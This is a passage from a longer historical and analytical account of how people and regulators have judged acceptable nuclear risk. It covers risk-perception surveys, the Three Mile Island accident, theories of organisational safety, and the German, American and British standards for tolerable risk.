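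Many of these ratings were correlated. A technology that seemed new, for example, usually seemed poorly understood as well. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that combines overlapping scales into a smaller number of factors, produced two that accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. The "unknown" factor was high for new, involuntary and poorly understood hazards whose harm was delayed. The "dread" factor was high for fatal and catastrophic hazards that people feared at a gut level. The two factors did not fully separate the scales, since the ratings for dread and for catastrophe counted about equally towards both.

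Nuclear power was an outlier on both. The survey came out before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot explain the result.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then gave the list to 15 specialists in risk assessment and reported the answers in *Rating the Risks* (1979). League members ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk of the 30, while the specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists' ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths quite closely. But League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate on the list for deaths in an ordinary year. They raised that estimate far more than any other for a disastrous year, so better figures on ordinary years would not have reassured them.

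### The survey repeated in 2013

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the same list and scales to 83 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small jobs. They dropped eight who had not read the instructions. The other 75 put the activities in much the same order as the League's members had, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Nuclear power scored 64 for risk, second only to handguns at 77.

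Two factors again explained most of the variation, though dread explained more than before. Nuclear power still ranked highest on dread but had fallen to tenth on the unknown factor. The new participants also gave lower risk scores to activities whose dangers they considered poorly understood. Lack of knowledge does not always make people more afraid, and some dangers, such as those of handguns, are well known.

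People had become more tolerant overall, calling about 66 percent of the present risks acceptable and 26 percent too high. Many of the activities had become safer since the 1970s, but the participants were also different. They disagreed more than the League's members, a fairly uniform group. Agreement about risk fell from 0.50 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

The results for acceptable risk did not replicate. In 1978, people had wanted larger risk reductions for activities they considered more dangerous, and had tolerated somewhat more risk in return for greater benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant correlation in either case. Their participants considered the existing risk from handguns about acceptable, but wanted nuclear power to be two or three times safer and cars five to eight times safer.

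Some of these averages look unreliable. The 33 people who had first rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer on average. If two-thirds of them had left it unchanged, the rest would have had to ask for it to be about 1,800 times safer, so a few extreme answers probably had a large effect. Both surveys were too small for a precise comparison, but together they suggest that such questionnaires are much more useful for finding out what people fear than for setting a limit on risk.

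### Choosing between options

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues argued that nobody accepts a risk on its own. People choose between options, each with benefits, costs and risks, and their choice depends on what else is available.

A town that needs a power station might have two offers at the same price. One plant would expose each neighbour to a yearly chance of death of one in a million, and the other to five in a million. The town would choose the safer plant. If a third company offered a plant ten times safer than that one, but which costs slightly more, the town might reject the one-in-a-million plant. If the only alternative to the five-in-a-million plant were regular blackouts, the town might accept that plant. The town would accept a different level of risk in each case, even though its people's values stayed the same.

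*Acceptable Risk* (1981) argued that no single number could express acceptable risk for every technology, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A regulator can still put a limit into a rule, but that limit reflects the alternatives available at the time. The book examined three ways of setting standards: professional judgement, comparison with past or natural risks, and formal analysis of costs and benefits. It found none of them adequate alone. Starr's curves and Häfele's comparison with natural radiation both used the second method, which relies on existing risks that may be higher than people want.

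Even people with the same options may disagree about them. Jackson and Kunreuther (1981), in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, point out that neighbours of a reactor all face roughly the same risk, whatever each would have chosen. One may want cheaper electricity and another fewer reactors. Economic analysis cannot decide between them without weighing one person's welfare against another's, so it cannot produce a single acceptable level of risk. People also disagree about whether a smaller chance of catastrophe is worth more expected deaths. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, also doubt that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

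According to Jackson and Kunreuther, the NRC avoided this disagreement by treating acceptability as a technical matter. It required an expensive emergency cooling system and, once satisfied with it, left core overheating out of the accidents it tested each plant against. After the Browns Ferry fire in 1975, it ordered better fire protection but rejected the argument that the fire showed cores could overheat. Manufacturers therefore had little reason to offer a reactor that might cope better with an overheated core. Nobody compared such a design with the existing ones, and the public had little chance to choose between them because it never saw the options.

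### How fair is safe enough?

A 1983 National Academy of Sciences report recommended that agencies keep the scientific assessment of a risk separate from decisions about what to do. Rayner and Cantor (1987), in *How Fair Is Safe Enough?*, objected to having experts first establish the facts about a risk and others then evaluate them in their political setting. They held that social relations are as much a part of risk as probability is. *The Role of Liability Preferences in Societal Technology Choices* traces the idea to a 1984 talk in which Rayner argued that "how fair" mattered more than "how safe" when societies choose technologies.

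Rayner and Cantor called this the fairness hypothesis. *Fairness hypothesis and managing the risks of societal technology choices*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists three issues a society has to settle: how to obtain consent from the people affected, how to distribute liability, and how to justify trust in the institutions in charge.

People who want consent may still disagree about what counts as consent. A company may infer it from residents not having moved away, much as Starr inferred acceptance from behaviour. A government may think a legislative vote is enough, while residents may want to vote themselves.

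The Price-Anderson Act, which caps what operators owe for an accident, shows why liability matters. A neighbour who thinks the operator should pay for all the damage can object to the cap however unlikely an accident is. Making the reactor ten times safer would reduce the expected damage but not change who pays for it.

Trust affects whether people believe a risk estimate. Few people can check a fault tree, so they have to judge whether the analysts who built it would report bad news. The AEC gave them reason for doubt when it withheld its update of WASH-740 from publication.

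The evidence for the fairness hypothesis was thin, since Rayner and Cantor supported it with only a pilot study. Fairness also cannot replace an estimate of the danger. Residents cannot give informed consent without some idea of what might happen, and an insurer needs a probability to set a premium. A reactor likely to melt down within ten years would not be a sensible choice even with a fair vote and full compensation. But the hypothesis explains why people may oppose a project even when they do not dispute its estimated risk.

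### The case for expert comparison

Defenders of calculation reply that policies based on public fear also cause deaths. Suppose a government can spend $100 million on a reactor modification that will prevent one death or on road barriers that will prevent 50. If it chooses the reactor because voters dread radiation, 49 more people will die. Nobody will know who they were, so newspapers won't connect their deaths with the decision.

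In *Risk within Reason* (1990), Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi argued that societies routinely make this kind of mistake. They thought Americans overreacted to unlikely but striking dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and did too little to reduce the risks of driving and diet. They also warned that people demand extravagant protection when somebody else pays for it. The nuclear industry complained that its regulator, the NRC, did something similar. Jackson and Kunreuther report that the NRC suggested spending up to $1,000 per unit reduction in the public's total radiation dose, but that companies said it enforced its exposure limits whatever the cost.

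Lay judgement can also be unstable. Jackson and Kunreuther cite evidence that people often ignore a possible catastrophe when its probability seems low enough, then buy a lot of insurance after one happens. When pressed, many say that another disaster is no more likely than before, or even less likely. A government that followed these moods would spend too little before an accident and too much afterwards.

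Comparisons of death rates are most useful when the alternatives provide the same benefit. According to an article from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Americans between 1982 and 1986 were 70 times as likely to die driving a route as flying it on a scheduled airline. This comparison is useful to a traveller who is afraid of flying, because both journeys end in the same city. The article also compared the toll of the Chernobyl accident with that of natural hazards, which is much less useful because accepting more reactors does not reduce the number of earthquakes.

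The argument about lost lives also depends on where the money would otherwise go. If a power company avoids a $100 million modification, it may cut its prices or pay its shareholders instead of building road barriers, and the 50 people on the roads would still die. The argument is strongest for a government department that divides one budget between several hazards.

Risk figures for rare accidents may be weak. Specialists could rank cars and smoking from long records of deaths, but for reactors they had to rely on estimates like those in the Reactor Safety Study. The Lewis committee had found that study's error bounds far too narrow. The League's members had some reason to consider a disastrous year as well as an ordinary one. But their dread was not evidence that a disaster was likely, and engineers could not use it to determine which safety measure would prevent the most deaths.

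Experts are therefore better placed to compare the likely effects of different options, provided they are open about the uncertainty. That does not entitle them to decide who should be exposed or how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves. A town may have good reasons to distrust a reactor's operator and reject the reactor, but if it gets its electricity from a coal plant instead, the smoke may kill more of its people than the reactor would have.

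## Three Mile Island, 1979: a small release and a large loss of trust

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had been in commercial service for three months when part of its core melted on 28 March 1979. The accident was the most serious ever at an American commercial nuclear power plant. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but public fear and distrust increased.

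### From a lost water supply to a melted core

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. So far this was a minor upset, but reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so the steam generators still needed water. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes shut, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

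Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. Plant staff had installed a light in the control room after the valve stuck open a year earlier. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, so it suggested that the valve had closed when it was still open.

Cooling water was now escaping as steam, and no instrument measured how much remained around the fuel. The designers had assumed that the reactor vessel would always be full. So the operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure. The open valve was at the top of this tank, so the level there rose while the reactor lost water.

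Emergency pumps had started to inject fresh water. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency flow within five minutes. Later they switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to shake as steam mixed with the water. The water level fell below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated. More than two hours after the accident began, someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. Engineers who examined the core years later found that about half of it had melted.

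The operators also overlooked the heat of the pipe beyond the relief valve, a sign that steam was passing through it. The pipe had already been hot for weeks because of a smaller leak. Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, argues in its *TMI 2 Fact Sheet* that the operators had learned to ignore this sign because the company was falsifying the leak rates it reported to the NRC. In 1984 the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one federal charge over its leak tests and did not contest six others. The case did not establish that the falsified tests caused the accident.

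### Doses and health

The NRC estimates that the two million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 millirem a year. Someone standing at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives similar figures for people living within 80 kilometres, an average of 1.5 millirem and a maximum of 85. The most exposed emergency worker received about 4,000 millirem.

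Government scientists projected about one extra cancer death over the lifetimes of everyone living within 50 miles of the plant. No study could detect such a small increase among the hundreds of thousands of cancer deaths expected in that population from other causes.

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh concluded that the release had negligible effects on physical health. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports later findings of small increases in the risk of lung cancer and leukaemia, and more thyroid cancer than expected in the counties studied, but no certain connection with the accident. In 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues reanalysed the Columbia data and found more lung cancer and leukaemia in areas where they estimated the radioactive plume had passed. If the official dose estimates are right, the radiation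 was too low to cause a detectable increase.

Some researchers think the official dose estimates are wrong. The monitor on the plant's vent stack went off its scale, so investigators had to estimate the release from other readings and the weather. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* cites hundreds of residents who described reddened skin, hair loss, nausea and vomiting. It argues for exposures of nearly 100,000 millirem, about 1,000 times the official maximum. Yet it accepts that the gamma radiation reaching residents was no greater than a year's natural background, so its case depends on an unconventional account of how radiation harms the body. Reddened skin and hair loss normally require even higher doses than it proposes.

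About 2,000 people sued the plant's former owners. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, a federal appeals court dismissed their cases in 2003. The court found no evidence that they had received radiation doses large enough to make them ill.

### Five days of contradictory statements

Much of what officials told residents that week was wrong or soon contradicted. J. Samuel Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) describes the confusion in detail. Walker, who preceded Wellock as the NRC's historian, grew up about 20 miles from the plant and wrote that the agency had placed no restrictions on him.

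On Wednesday morning Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relying on the company's information, told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he said that the company had given the state conflicting information and that the situation was more complex than the company had first admitted.

On Friday a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant's vent. NRC officials near Washington mistook this for a reading taken in a residential area and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, told his colleagues that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

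By Saturday some NRC specialists feared that hydrogen trapped in the reactor vessel might explode. A company vice-president said the crisis was over, but Harold Denton, the NRC official President Carter had sent to the site, said it was not. On Sunday other specialists showed that the hydrogen could not explode because the vessel contained no free oxygen.

NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, estimates that the governor advised about 3,400 people to leave. A telephone survey summarised by the NRC's Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research found that about 144,000 people left, 39 percent of everyone within 15 miles. Other surveys gave somewhat higher numbers. On average, people travelled 100 miles and stayed away for five days, mostly with friends or relatives.

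Leaving was a reasonable precaution given what people knew that weekend, even though the danger turned out to be small. Most people who left spent a few days away from home while the regulator tried to find out whether the reactor might explode. For some, such as hospital patients, leaving could itself be dangerous.

### What people had reason to conclude

Many nuclear engineers saw the accident as a success for their safety systems and thought the public had mistaken a very expensive equipment failure for a disaster. The operators had made serious mistakes and half the core had melted, yet the reactor vessel and the containment building had held almost all the dangerous material.

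Others thought the public had learned something about risk estimates that could not be inferred from the radiation doses. An analyst who estimates the probability of an operator's mistake assumes certain training, instruments and procedures, and also assumes that manufacturers will pass on warnings and regulators will act on them. The accident gave residents evidence that some of these assumptions were wrong.

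President Carter appointed a 12-member commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, agreed with the engineers about health, concluding that the main effect had been severe but short-lived mental stress. The commission also found that even if the whole core had melted, the containment building and the rock beneath it would very probably have prevented a large release, though the commission could not be certain.

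The Kemeny commission was much harsher about the people and organisations in charge. It found that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but that their training was poor and their procedures confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to separate the important ones from the rest.

The commission also found that the industry had been warned. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also built by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also saw the pressurizer filling and cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox later warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company still had not sent Three Mile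 Island clear new instructions when the accident happened there, 13 months after his first memo.

The commission found that the belief at the NRC that reactors were safe enough had become a conviction. The agency had concentrated on large pipe breaks and given too little attention to small leaks and the people who had to deal with them. The commission concluded that such faults in the system had made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable". It found no systematic cover-up and attributed most of the false statements to confusion. Its members discussed a pause in building new reactors, but no version won a majority.

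One accident could reasonably change someone's estimate of the risk a great deal. Suppose a person had thought it equally likely that cores melted once in 20,000 reactor-years, as Rasmussen's team had estimated, or once in 2,000. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. The chance of at least one melt in that time is about 2 percent at the lower rate and 18 percent at the higher one. After the accident, the person should be about 90 percent sure of the higher rate, because a melt was about nine times as likely at that rate.

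But the same person should also have become more confident that a core could melt without killing anyone outside the plant, as Rasmussen's team had expected of most melts. Critics tended to emphasise the accident's evidence that meltdowns were more likely than many experts had assumed, while engineers emphasised its evidence that containment could work. The Kemeny report gives the public good grounds for distrusting the company and the NRC, but much weaker grounds for believing that the release had made people ill.

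When the owners wanted to restart the undamaged Unit 1, a residents' group argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm this would cause. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in 1983. It held that the National Environmental Policy Act covered harm from changes to the physical environment, and that distress caused by the risk of an accident was too remote from any such change. Unit 1 restarted in 1985.

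### Signal events and social amplification

In *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, Paul Slovic called such accidents signals because they affect opinion mainly through what they seem to reveal about a technology. A train crash may kill dozens of people without changing anyone's view of railways, because people think they understand how trains crash, while a small reactor accident may suggest that worse ones are coming. Slovic found that an accident's value as a signal depended on how high the hazard ranked on the dread and unknown scales, and nuclear power already ranked high on both.

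*The Social Amplification of Risk*, by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988), describes how such a signal spreads. News of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, government agencies, campaign groups and friends, which each select some of the information, interpret it and pass it on. The perceived risk tends to grow when coverage is extensive or dramatic, when experts disagree in public, and when the words and images already have a strong meaning for the audience.

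People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have further costs. They may move away, sue, stop buying local products or demand new rules. These secondary effects can spread from one plant to its owner, then to the whole industry and even to other technologies.

Hundreds of reporters came to Harrisburg after the accident at Three Mile Island and heard the company and the NRC contradict each other. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a company that hides its safety problems, had opened 12 days before the accident. Afterwards the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, so owners of unfinished reactors in other states paid for an accident they had not caused.

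Kasperson and colleagues also described the opposite process, attenuation, in which people pay too little attention to a hazard such as radon gas in their homes. This can happen among experts as easily as among reporters. In the Davis-Besse incident, a warning lost urgency as it passed from engineer to engineer, and nobody acted on it in time.

The word "amplification" suggests that society made a correct signal louder. Steve Rayner criticised this metaphor, borrowed from electronics, in a commentary published the same year. The response was enormously amplified if the original signal is the radiation dose, but if it is the state of the company and its regulator, the Kemeny report suggests that people had previously heard too little. The framework helps explain why the reaction spread so far, but it cannot show whether the reaction was justified.

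### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the Kemeny commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will occasionally have a serious accident however well people operate and manage them. He called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from the design of the system.

Perrow classified systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. A car assembly line is fairly simple, and managers can stop it while they fix a fault. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely causes another to fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so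 a few small failures can combine unexpectedly and may cause damage before anyone understands what is happening.

Adding safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. The indicator light at Three Mile Island is an example. Perrow also thought that operators of such plants need to be free to think for themselves because the system is complex, but need to follow orders exactly and at once because it is tightly coupled. He did not think an organisation could do both, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power.

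A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to operate hazardous technology safely. They observed air traffic controllers, a nuclear power station and the crews of aircraft carriers, who launch and land jets on a crowded deck with very few serious accidents. Carrier crews normally follow a strict hierarchy, but when the pace increases, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, check one another's work, and reward people for reporting their own mistakes.

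This research shows that people can run some complex and tightly coupled systems more reliably than Perrow expected. But the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and a good record over a decade or two is weak evidence about accidents expected once in thousands of years. Carrier crews also practise landings every day, whereas reactor crews can practise for a melting core only in a simulator. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. He found many close calls in the records and judged that they fitted Perrow's theory better.

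The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out in 2001 that the accident at Three Mile Island was more foreseeable than Perrow's theory implied, because the Davis-Besse incident had already shown how the failures could combine. The manufacturer would probably have prevented the accident if it had circulated that warning properly. It is still unclear whether good management can catch every such combination, including those that have never happened before.

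### Public opinion before and after

In a July 1977 poll by CBS News and *The New York Times*, about 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear power plants and 21 percent disapproved. In April 1979, days after the accident, approval had fallen to 46 percent and disapproval had risen to 41 percent.

Opposition to nuclear power was already growing before the accident. In Harris polls, the share of the public opposed to building more nuclear plants rose from about 20% in 1975 to about 30% in 1978, then to roughly 40% just after the accident. The accident seems to have added about as much opposition in a few weeks as the previous three years had. This comparison is rough because the questions and samples differed between polls.

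In April 1979 about two-thirds of respondents told Gallup that nuclear plants should cut back operations until stricter safety rules were in force, up from about four in ten in 1976. This suggests that many people doubted the regulation more than the technology and did not necessarily want existing plants closed. Support for nuclear power recovered somewhat in the following months, but by the early 1980s opponents of new plants outnumbered supporters in most polls.

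Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident. American power companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected since the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a project that took ten years. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that, after inflation, the cost of building a unit of nuclear capacity more than doubled between plants finished in 1971 and those finished in 1978. The accident made matters worse by bringing new safety requirements and delays for plants already under construction, but most companies would have had little reason to order a reactor in 1980 even without it.

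### An industry that inspects itself

The Kemeny commission urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that plants met them. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. They had a strong motive, because another accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. A 1975 change to the Price-Anderson Act also required every reactor owner to contribute toward damages if one had a major accident.

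INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other companies to each plant about every two years. They spend a couple of weeks watching operators and maintenance crews, then compare what they see with the best practice elsewhere. INPO also circulates reports of equipment failures and near misses, so that operators at every plant learn about incidents like the one at Davis-Besse. It rates each plant and presents the ratings to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. Poor ratings embarrass the executives in front of their peers and can raise their companies' insurance premiums.

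INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board that management had failed, and the most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that peer pressure worked partly because companies knew the NRC could step in if it failed.

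American reactors became much more reliable in these years. In 1980 they generated about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by 2000 they generated about 88 percent. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Fewer shutdowns mean fewer minor upsets that can lead to an accident.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC introduced many changes over the same period, including better operator training, regular emergency drills and at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Owners also had a financial reason to keep their reactors running, and some weaker plants closed or changed hands. No similar group of American plants stayed outside INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. Rees's interviews and the Peach Bottom case make it plausible that INPO had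 an effect, but they do not show how large it was.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak freely. This probably helps inspectors find problems, but residents who distrust the operator cannot use the ratings to check whether the plant has improved. Inspectors also miss problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The corrosion had continued for years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

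## Official limits on tolerable risk, from 1978 to the British review of 2025

Before inspectors can check whether a plant meets its safety requirements, someone has to decide how much risk those requirements may leave. Between 1978 and 1992, a German court, the NRC and a British safety agency each published an answer for nuclear power. The court declined to give a number, while the NRC and the British agency gave figures that people have argued about ever since.

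### Kalkar and practical reason

In 1972 West German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A breeder turns uranium into plutonium that can be used as fuel, and supporters hoped it would make the country less dependent on imported uranium. Josef Maas, a farmer near the site, sued to stop the project.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 allowed a permit only if the builder had taken the precautions necessary according to the state of science and technology. If scientists considered a precaution necessary but engineers could not yet build it, officials had to refuse the permit. But the Act did not set an acceptable probability of an accident, and parliament had passed it long before anyone planned to build a commercial breeder. In 1977 the higher administrative court in Münster, which was hearing Maas's appeal, asked the Federal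 Constitutional Court whether parliament could leave such a serious decision to licensing officials.

The Constitutional Court upheld the Act on 8 August 1978. The judges agreed that the state had a duty to protect life and health, but reasoned that a law demanding absolute certainty would rule out almost every technology that needs a permit, because human knowledge comes from experience and is never complete. They held that estimates based on practical reason had to be enough, so officials could grant a permit if the best available knowledge practically excluded serious damage. They considered any uncertainty beyond that unavoidable, and said all citizens had to bear it as part of living in society.

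The judges also reasoned that putting a fixed figure in the law would tie protection to what was known in the year parliament chose it, while a standard of "the state of science and technology" becomes stricter as scientists learn more. They left the political question of whether the country should have breeder reactors to parliament and the government.

Häfele, who had led West Germany's breeder programme, had started from much the same premise as the court but wanted the state to allow repeated public debate about the uncertainty. The court required citizens to bear that uncertainty once officials and their experts were satisfied.

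In its Kalkar judgment, the court settled who had to bear the remaining risk, but not how small that risk had to be. In 1977 an administrative court in Freiburg had blocked a reactor at Wyhl because the design had no concrete shield to protect people if the reactor vessel burst. A burst was extremely unlikely, but the judges thought the consequences too terrible to rely on that. In 1982 a higher court, applying the same Act to the same reactor, decided that the vessel was reliable enough without a shield. A numerical limit might have made the disagreement clearer, but it would not have ended it if the risk estimates were as uncertain as those in the German Risk Study of 1979.

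Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia would not license it to operate. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991, after it had cost about 7 billion marks, and the site is now an amusement park.

### The American safety goals

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC came under pressure to explain how safe a reactor had to be, and it answered with a percentage. It published a draft policy in 1982, tried out a revised version from 1983 and adopted the final statement in August 1986. The commissioners began with two goals in words. Living near a nuclear plant should not add significantly to anyone's risk of death or illness, and the risk to society should be no greater than that from other practical ways of generating electricity.

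They then put numbers on the first goal. For the average person living within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of dying in other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

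| Cause of death | Existing risk per year | Most that a plant should add (0.1 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | about 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Cancer | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |

Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. Cancer from other causes kills about 200 of them a year, or about 8,000 over the plant's 40 years of operation. The objective allows the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year, or eight over the same period. No study could detect so small an increase, so the only way to check whether the plant meets the objective is to calculate its risk with a probabilistic risk assessment.

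The accident objective limits the frequency of core melts multiplied by the chance that a melt promptly kills a neighbour. If the core melts once in 10,000 years, that chance must be below 1 in 200 to keep the neighbour's risk below 1 in 2 million a year. A plant with more frequent melts can still meet the objective if its containment is good enough.

Two of the five commissioners, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, published separate views regretting that the statement had no explicit limit on core melts. The NRC's staff had told Congress in 1985 that the chance of a severe core accident somewhere in the United States within 20 years was about 45 percent, which corresponds to about 3 in 10,000 a year at each of 100 reactors. A fleet with that accident rate could meet both objectives for deaths and still lose the public's confidence. A single core melt had already damaged that confidence,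 even though the radiation doses were very small. In 1990 the commission endorsed 1 in 10,000 a year as a supporting benchmark for core damage.

The commissioners chose 0.1 percent because it was low enough that people living near a plant should have no special reason to worry. They did not calculate the figure, and they explained that a plant above it would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk. Like Starr, they measured a new risk against existing ones, but they allowed only a thousandth of the existing risk.

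Because the limit is tied to existing deaths, the permitted risk from reactors would halve if safer cars halved the number of accidental deaths, even if reactors were no more dangerous and opinions of nuclear power had not changed. The final version made the cancer limit harder to meet by averaging the risk over people within ten miles of the plant, rather than the 50 miles used in the 1983 version. Most people within 50 miles live far from the plant and would receive small doses, so including them lowers the average.

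Both objectives limit individual risk, not societal risk, so they are no stricter near a city than near a village. They also leave out contaminated land and the cost of moving away. They are goals, so a plant that misses one has not broken the law, but the NRC uses them to decide whether new safety rules are worth their cost.

### Sizewell B and the British bands

Britain's limits came out of a planning inquiry. The Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build a pressurised water reactor, the same general type as those at Three Mile Island, at Sizewell on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, heard evidence on 340 days between 1983 and 1985 and recommended approval in his 1987 report. He also asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, to publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable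 (Fingleton, 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*).

The HSE published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. It chose the word "tolerability" deliberately, because tolerating a risk is different from not minding it. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit and expect somebody to keep it under control. In 2001 the HSE extended the scheme to every industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

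| Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | Band | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | The activity must not continue in this form, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Tolerable | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | The legal duty still applies, but regulators ordinarily ask for nothing more |

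The HSE based the upper limit on accident records. In the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as parts of mining, about one worker in 1,000 died each year, so it used that rate as the limit for workers. It set a limit ten times lower, 1 in 10,000, for the public, who do not choose the risk or earn a wage from it. This was close to the average risk of dying on British roads. For new nuclear power stations, the HSE suggested a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000.

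Roads have since become much safer. Accidents on them now kill about 1,600 people a year in Britain, or roughly one person in 40,000, but the upper limit is still 1 in 10,000. Someone has to decide to change the British limit, whereas the American objective would have tightened automatically as roads became safer.

The bands apply to individuals, so the HSE needed another limit for large accidents. In its 2001 guidance, it proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency at one site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure came from an earlier judgement about Canvey Island, an area of refineries and gas tanks in the Thames estuary, where the government had decided to let the industry stay.

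### As low as reasonably practicable

Most industrial risks fall in the middle band, where the rule is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This duty is older than nuclear power. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for the widow of a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Board had propped up some stretches of roadway but not that one, and argued that it could not reasonably be expected to prop up all of them. The court rejected this argument because the Board had not shown that the cost of making the roadway safe outweighed the danger.

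Lord Justice Asquith interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The employer is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two and the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. An employer therefore has to spend somewhat more than the safety is worth, and has to prove that any further measure would be excessive. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 also uses the phrase "reasonably practicable".

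To make this comparison in figures, an analyst needs a monetary value for preventing a death. Economists usually ask people what they would pay for a small improvement in safety. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The HSE's 2001 guidance used about £1 million, and twice that for deaths from cancer.

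The analyst also needs to know how much disproportion is "gross". According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of 10 for a plant at the upper limit and 1 for a plant at the lower limit. The operator of a plant at the upper limit can refuse a measure only if the measure costs more than ten times the value of the deaths it would prevent.

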